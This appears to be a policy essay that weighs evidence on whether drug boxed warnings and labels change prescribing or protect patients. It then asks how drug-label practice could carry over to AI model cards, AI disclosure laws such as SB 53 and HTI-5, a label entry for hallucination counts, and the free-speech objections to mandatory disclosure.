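Whether the warning protected anyone is less clear. *Montelukast Use and the Risk of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Events in Children* (Wintzell, Brenner and colleagues, 2025) compared 26,462 Swedish children who took montelukast with 47,829 who took another type of asthma drug. The montelukast group had 2.39 cases of psychiatric problems per 100 patient-years, and the other group had 2.41. Suicidal behavior was so rare that the study could not rule out even a doubling of that risk. An FDA analysis of more than 450,000 patients also found no significant increase, according to CHEST Physician's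 *FDA warning on montelukast linked to prescription decline for asthma*, though some other studies have found one. The asthma specialist Sami Hossri told the magazine that the warning was still justified as a precaution.

Doctors responded to the boxed warning without good evidence that the drug causes the harm, so a fall in prescribing is a poor measure of whether a warning was correct.

### Antidepressants and hormone therapy

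The most heated dispute is over antidepressants for young people. The FDA warned in 2003 that the drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents, added a boxed warning in 2005, and extended it to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely.

Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings, 11 of which met their standards for research design. Only one of the 11 measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence that monitoring increased. The Hospitalist reports that doctor visits for depression fell by 20 to 40 percent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 percent. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers treat as a sign of suicide attempts, then rose markedly, as did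 suicides. *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* reports that Soumerai wants the FDA to make the boxed warning a routine one or remove it.

Defenders of the warning deny that it caused suicides. In *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides* (2021), a letter about an earlier study from the same research group, Glen Spielmans and Peter Parry argued that treatment had barely declined. They cited evidence that antidepressant use among children and adolescents fell by less than one percentage point between 2000 and 2010, that prescription rates had returned to their old level by 2009, and that there was no decrease among adolescents diagnosed with major depression. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, objects that the 2024 review relies on correlations across whole populations. Critics of the warning reply that some of the studies Spielmans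 and Parry cite have no data from before the warning, so they cannot show what would have happened without it.

Some of these figures are compatible. Few young people take antidepressants, so a drop of less than one percentage point can still be a sizable share of those who do. The two camps also rely on evidence about different questions. The placebo-controlled trials that led to the warning can show whether an antidepressant makes suicidal thoughts more likely in the person taking it, while time series can suggest what happens to a population when a warning leads doctors to treat fewer people. Antidepressants could therefore raise the risk for some patients even if the warning did more harm than good overall. The evidence that care declined is stronger than the evidence that the decline led to suicides, because many other things affect a national suicide rate.

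Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, looked at studies that follow individual patients and found no increase in completed suicide among younger people. British regulators are nevertheless moving toward more warnings. The UK medicines agency (MHRA, 2026) announced new and updated patient information for antidepressants in October. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings*, reports that pharmacies may also stock a card about suicidal behavior before it appears in medicine packs.

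Menopausal hormone therapy may show what happens when a boxed warning is removed. CancerNetwork's *FDA removes black box warning for breast cancer and other indications* recounts that the 2003 box followed a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative. *2007 to 2023 Saw Decline in Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that hormone use fell among women aged 40 and older over that period. It is hard to say how much of the decline the box caused, because doctors and patients had also heard about the trial itself.

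The FDA's announcement in November 2025 only began the removal, since each product needs a new label. The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026, and 29 companies have submitted changes at its request. On October 30 it approved three more labels, all for estrogen patches, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The box on these patches no longer includes statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia, but the label still warns about heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere. RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings* reports that the agency also asked companies to drop the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time.

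The Medical Letter, a journal that reviews drugs for doctors, predicted that the new labels would increase use. By September 2026, women were struggling to find estrogen patches and some doctors wanted the FDA to declare a shortage, according to *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action* (CBS News, 2026). *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action* (Miller, 2026) also reports rising demand. This fits the prediction, but publicity around the FDA's decision may have increased demand as much as the label text did.

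### Hospitals and insurers

The anti-nausea drug droperidol shows how a warning can change what doctors do without persuading them. Its 2001 boxed warning covered torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, and included instructions to take an electrocardiogram (ECG) before giving the drug and to keep monitoring for two to three hours afterwards. *The Incidence of QT Prolongation and Torsades des Pointes* (Cole, Lee and colleagues) reports that sales fell by 90 percent within a year. *Does low-dose droperidol administration increase the risk of drug-induced QT prolongation* (2007), a study of surgical patients, estimated that the share who received the drug fell from about 12 percent to zero.

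*After the black box warning* (Jacoby, Fulton and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 207 people at a national emergency medicine meeting, taken ten months after droperidol got its boxed warning. Of these, 97 percent knew about the warning and 71 percent no longer used the drug. But only 11 percent of those who had stopped gave patient safety as a reason, while 42 percent cited the monitoring requirements and 42 percent said their hospital had dropped droperidol from its formulary, the list of medicines it stocks. Of the doctors who still used it, just 12 percent did the ECG first.

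The danger now looks small. Cole and colleagues reviewed the records of 16,546 emergency patients who had received droperidol before the warning and found one case of torsades de pointes, in a patient who survived. That result is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 3,000. Most patients never had an ECG, so the study could have missed milder effects. The FDA had based the warning partly on about 270 reports of harm, but 71 of them arrived on a single day and one cardiac arrest appeared five times. Production problems later made droperidol scarce, and it did not become widely available again until 2019.

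Insurers, like hospitals, can restrict the use of a drug. They can stop covering it, require their approval for each prescription (prior authorization), or make patients try another drug first (step therapy). *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes* (Dhruva, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2017) examined ten new boxed warnings about death or heart risks on nine drugs. Each drug had a safer alternative, so insurers had good reason to act. Medicare drug plans had, on average, become stricter two years after five of the ten warnings. For seven of the drugs, most plans still provided coverage without restrictions.

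Rosiglitazone received two of these warnings. Coverage did not change significantly after the first, a 2007 warning about heart failure. After a stronger 2011 warning about heart attacks, the share of plans that covered the drug without restrictions fell from 57 to 32 percent within a year. Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, was even slower to respond, and only two state programs restricted the drug after the 2007 warning. Dhruva and colleagues did not measure whether stricter coverage led to fewer prescriptions.

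An institution can also magnify the effect of a mistaken warning. After the FDA's early communications about varenicline, the quit-smoking drug that later gained and then lost a boxed warning, the veterans' health system added its own safety measures, and its doctors prescribed less of the drug. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* could not separate the effects of those measures from the effects of the FDA's warnings. Use also fell by 38 percent in Medicaid. The study warns that because smoking is so deadly, the decline may have harmed public health.

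### Putting numbers on the label

Most warnings list what could go wrong but not how well the drug works, so patients have little to weigh the risk against. To fix this, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed the "drug facts box", a table that compares people who took the drug with people who took a placebo. The box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, for example, shows that people on the drug fell asleep in 30 minutes instead of 45 and slept 37 minutes longer, according to WMRA (2014), a public radio station.

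Two randomized trials published in 2009 compared drug advertisements that had the usual page of small print with the same advertisements that had a drug facts box instead, according to HCPLive. One trial used advertisements for two heartburn drugs, and the other used advertisements for two drugs that prevent heart disease. The drug names were invented but the data were real, according to Dartmouth Medicine. One heartburn drug was clearly better than the other, and 68 percent of participants who saw the box chose it, compared with 31 percent of those who saw the small print.

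Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, these trials are stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the prescribing studies. But the participants made hypothetical choices, with no doctor, price or insurer involved, and the trials did not track what they later took.

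## Which parts of drug labeling AI documentation has and lacks

A drug label has a fixed format, a stated use and evidence behind each claim. It is also part of a system in which an agency reviews the text, reports of harm lead to revisions, trained readers use the label, and companies face penalties for getting it wrong. AI developers already publish uses and test results, though unevenly. They have far less of this system, and the US government is about to drop one of the few rules that required any AI disclosure in medicine.

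### What the cards contain

A doctor who wants a drug's contraindications can turn to section 4 of any insert in the current format. AI documentation has no such standard layout. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them.

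The longer system cards from leading companies also vary in what they cover. Mamirov and colleagues compared five sets of documents in late 2025. Of these, OpenAI's GPT-5 documents had the most extensive safety tests, including red teaming by several outside organizations. Meta's Llama 4 documents stressed the environmental footprint, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documents included an assessment of the model's welfare.

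The lack of a standard format is the easiest gap to close. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 core fields that every developer of a high-impact model would complete in a form that software can read and compare. The FDA did something similar for drug labels in 1979 and 2006, and a site that hosts models could require these fields without waiting for a law.

A model card can include a heading and still leave the section empty. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. About 74 percent described the model's training, but only 17.4 percent had a section on limitations and 15.4 percent had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent had a limitations section and 47 percent had an evaluation section. In the 2025 sample, roughly 65 percent of cards mentioned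 safety evaluation and 60 percent mentioned out-of-scope uses, often superficially. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

Mamirov and colleagues also scored the public documentation of 50 models for completeness. Large developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic earned about 80 percent of the points, while most providers fell below 60 percent. The documentation lost the most points on deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety. On hallucinations, it lost 124 of 200 possible points. Three AI models assigned the scores by majority vote, judging whether information was present, not whether it was true.

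*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from guidelines, documentation frameworks and existing model cards, and checked ten cards against them. All ten covered the quality of the model's data, training or results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None explained how the developer would keep checking accuracy over time. Fairness, explainability and user autonomy got little attention. Half of the cards came from a pool that earlier studies had praised, so ordinary cards are probably worse.

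Even a full evaluation section is weaker evidence than its counterpart in a drug insert. Drug makers must support an indication with controlled studies, while AI developers choose their own tests. A hospital cannot tell from a high mathematics score whether a model summarizes patient records safely. Developers could close this gap for narrow claims by testing every use they state.

### What the law requires

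Several laws now require some AI documentation, but they rarely give an outsider the power to approve it.

| Law | What developers must document | Does anyone outside the company approve the text? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Intended uses and restrictions for each new frontier model; large developers add a safety framework and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | No |
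| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A safety framework, for large frontier developers | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties for large frontier developers | No, but independent auditors must examine them every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and instructions for use | Usually not, though an independent body examines some products, including many medical devices |
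| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation for regulators on request, and information for companies that build on the model | No |
| US health-software rule HTI-1, AI duties end December 28, 2026 | 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied with certified health records software | No |

California lets developers put the required facts about a model in its system card, which gives the card some legal standing there. Illinois goes furthest of the three states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes its law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers. An annual audit may catch a misleading document, but the FDA approves the wording of an insert before the drug is first sold.

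The instructions for use that the EU requires for high-risk AI systems come closest to a package insert. They must state the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, and human oversight measures. Organizations that use the system must follow the instructions, whereas a doctor may depart from a drug's label. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months.

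Hospitals in the United States are about to lose the 31 disclosures that the Duke team had built into its updated Model Facts label. ONC, the federal health technology office that wrote HTI-1, deletes them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5 that came out on October 28. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the rule also deletes the duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and to keep the information about them up to date.

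ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). It had previously estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose better tools for detecting sepsis and save up to $3 billion over ten years. But it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one of the disclosures, or that the disclosures had improved care. Software vendors had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. Vendors also complained that competitors outside the certification program did not have to make the same disclosures.

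This is weak evidence for abolishing the rule. The disclosures had existed for only a year, and ONC relied on a letter from the vendors' trade association for its account of clinicians' behavior. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. The history of droperidol supports their point, since many doctors stopped using the drug because their hospital had dropped it.

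Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. From December 28, a hospital that wants to know what data a vendor used to build a sepsis alert will have to ask for it in the contract. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get an answer.

### After a product goes on sale

Varenicline gained and then lost its boxed warning as the evidence changed, though the pill stayed the same. An AI model card can become outdated faster because developers also change the model. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely updated the documentation to match major updates to a model.

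The state laws require incident reports, but only for a narrow class of events tied to catastrophic dangers. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers would not normally have to report that a chatbot regularly gives bad advice about medication, and a report does not by itself change the information on the model card. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are broader and cover serious harm to a person's health.

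Medicare's trial of AI for prior authorization shows what monitoring AI in everyday use can uncover. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62 percent of requests in Texas, and that clinicians' review raised the figure to 84 percent. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A regulator could close much of the gap between AI documentation and drug labeling by routinely collecting such figures and requiring a new model card when they reveal a problem.

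California can also fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's fines will reach the same amount for a first violation, and the EU's can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But California's law leaves the model on sale, whereas selling a drug with a false or misleading label is itself illegal. The larger weakness is that someone must discover that a card is false before the developer can be penalized for it, and few outsiders have the access to do so.

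### Who reads the cards

Package inserts are written for readers with medical training and a duty to the patient. Some AI tools have a similar intermediary, such as the hospital committee that decides whether to install them. CHAI, a coalition that promotes its own model card for health AI, reports that the card gave such teams a useful starting point, but that they also wanted information on continuous monitoring, the vendor's response to incidents, and managing the vendor over a long contract. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually has no intermediary. Companies and hospitals could train people for this role, but a consumer product would need a label that works without them.

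There is still little research on how people use AI labels. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay et al., 2025) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about prototype labels modeled on the EU's energy labels. Participants liked the simplicity, although some misunderstood parts of the labels. Their trust depended mainly on how usable a label was and how credible its issuer was. They disagreed over whether companies should certify themselves or have a third party do it. Five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers, and none had to make a real decision using the labels.

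Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed model cards increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads rose by 29 percent for one batch of 16 models, with no significant change in the control group. In the other batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as in the control group. Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after that batch received its cards and may have hidden an effect.

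Downloads are a weak measure of safer use because they don't show what anyone did with the model. A good card should sometimes lower them, because some developers will see from it that the model is wrong for the job. Prescribing figures have the same flaw when used to measure the effect of drug warnings. A better experiment would give some hospital teams a model with its card and others the same model without it, then count how many in each group approved it for a task it could not do safely.

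### A product without an indication

The hardest part of the drug label to copy is the indication, which states what the drug is approved to treat. Calling a use off-label is informative only because a drug's label covers so few uses. A general-purpose model may write code, explain contracts and discuss medical symptoms. If its card gives the intended use as "general assistance", hardly any use is off-label. Listing only the tasks that the developer has tested thoroughly would make so many uses off-label that the term would no longer be a useful warning.

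Usage policies do not address off-label use. They forbid misuse, such as making weapons, whereas off-label use is often sensible but has less evidence behind it. A card would have to separate tasks the developer forbids from tasks nobody has tested.

Putting the information in layers would help with the mismatch between readers. *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety* (Gilbert, 2025) argues that cards for general-purpose models in health care must link to deeper layers of open and detailed information, fit in with regulation, and go through user testing. A patient could read a short summary, while a hospital's technical staff could follow the links to the results for a particular task. But layers only organize evidence, so if nobody has tested a model on pediatric dosing, no layer will contain those results.

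A second reply is to label each deployed product instead of the model underneath it. Ghassemi's billing-code tool would have an indication even if it ran on a general-purpose model, and its maker could test it for that one task. Under EU law, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, already becomes legally responsible for it as the provider and takes on the provider's documentation duties.

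Product labels need information from both companies, because the firm that builds the billing tool usually doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know how well the tool works in a particular clinic. Keeping the label accurate would also require new tests whenever the developer changed the model. General chatbots would still be hard to label, because the deployed product is itself general-purpose. For these, the most realistic option may be to list common uses, give the evidence for each, and state where there is none, as drug inserts do when a drug lacks evidence in children.

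### A label entry for wrong answers

Some risks arise in many uses, so a label could report them even without an indication. Wrong answers are a good test case because the independent firm Artificial Analysis already measures them. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the firm's AA-Omniscience test, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

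GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59 percent means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59 percent instead of admitting that it didn't know. A shopper might misread the rate as the share of all questions the model gets wrong. That share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. The table applies the two rates to 1,000 questions, with invented numbers of correct answers and no partly correct ones.

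| Hallucination rate | Correct (assumed) | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 800 | 118 | 82 | 13% |
| 59% | 500 | 295 | 205 | 37% |
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| 4% | 200 | 32 | 768 | 14% |

If two models are equally accurate, the one with the lower rate is far less likely to mislead. But a model that knows little can have a 4 percent rate and still be wrong in 14 percent of the answers it gives, slightly more than a knowledgeable model with a 59 percent rate. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The label should therefore give the counts of correct, wrong and declined answers, much as the drug facts box shows benefit beside harm.

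Effort settings complicate the comparison further. They control how much computation a model spends on an answer. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and its 11 percent rate for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, applies to high effort. A user on the default setting may get different results from either. A regulator would have to fix the setting, the questions, the rules for partly correct answers, and whether the model may search the web. It would also have to keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them, and decide which updates require a new test. With those choices made, the entry could be short:

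> On the standard test of 1,000 factual questions, at the default setting and without web search, this model answered __ correctly and __ wrongly, and declined to answer __. Version and date tested: __. Accuracy on questions about a user's own medical care has not been established.

The numbers would cover only short factual questions. A model that does well on them may still invent details when it summarizes a long document, so summarization would need its own entry.

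### Free speech and small firms

Any such entry would face a constitutional objection in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault makes this argument on behalf of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and has a financial stake in lighter rules. He cites two federal appeals court rulings against California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court struck down a requirement that companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked required reports on how social media companies moderate content. Perault argues that forcing AI developers to speculate about future dangers or bias would likewise make them express opinions on disputed questions.

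He also argues that disclosure rules favor large companies. A startup may have no lawyer on staff, yet face different requirements in each state and penalties for mistakes. The new state laws partly address this, since their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The same case law behind the speech objection also lets the government require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. Perault accepts this and proposes a mandatory fact sheet with items such as the model's release date, its supported languages and the date its training data ends. He would also allow scores on well-established benchmarks. His list has no warnings or intended uses, so it would be closer to the description section of an insert than to its safety sections.

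Counts of wrong answers on an agreed test have a good chance of being accepted as factual. A warning that a chatbot may damage users' mental health would be easier to challenge while the evidence is disputed. The boxed warning could be especially hard to copy for AI because the FDA can require one before anyone has proved that the drug causes the harm.

Perault's concern for startups also conflicts with the best reply to the missing indication. He would require the fact sheet only from companies that develop base models. Firms that adapt those models would have to disclose, at most, facts they already know, such as their own model's performance. But those firms often decide what the product is for, and if they don't test it for that use, the base model's developer is unlikely to do so.
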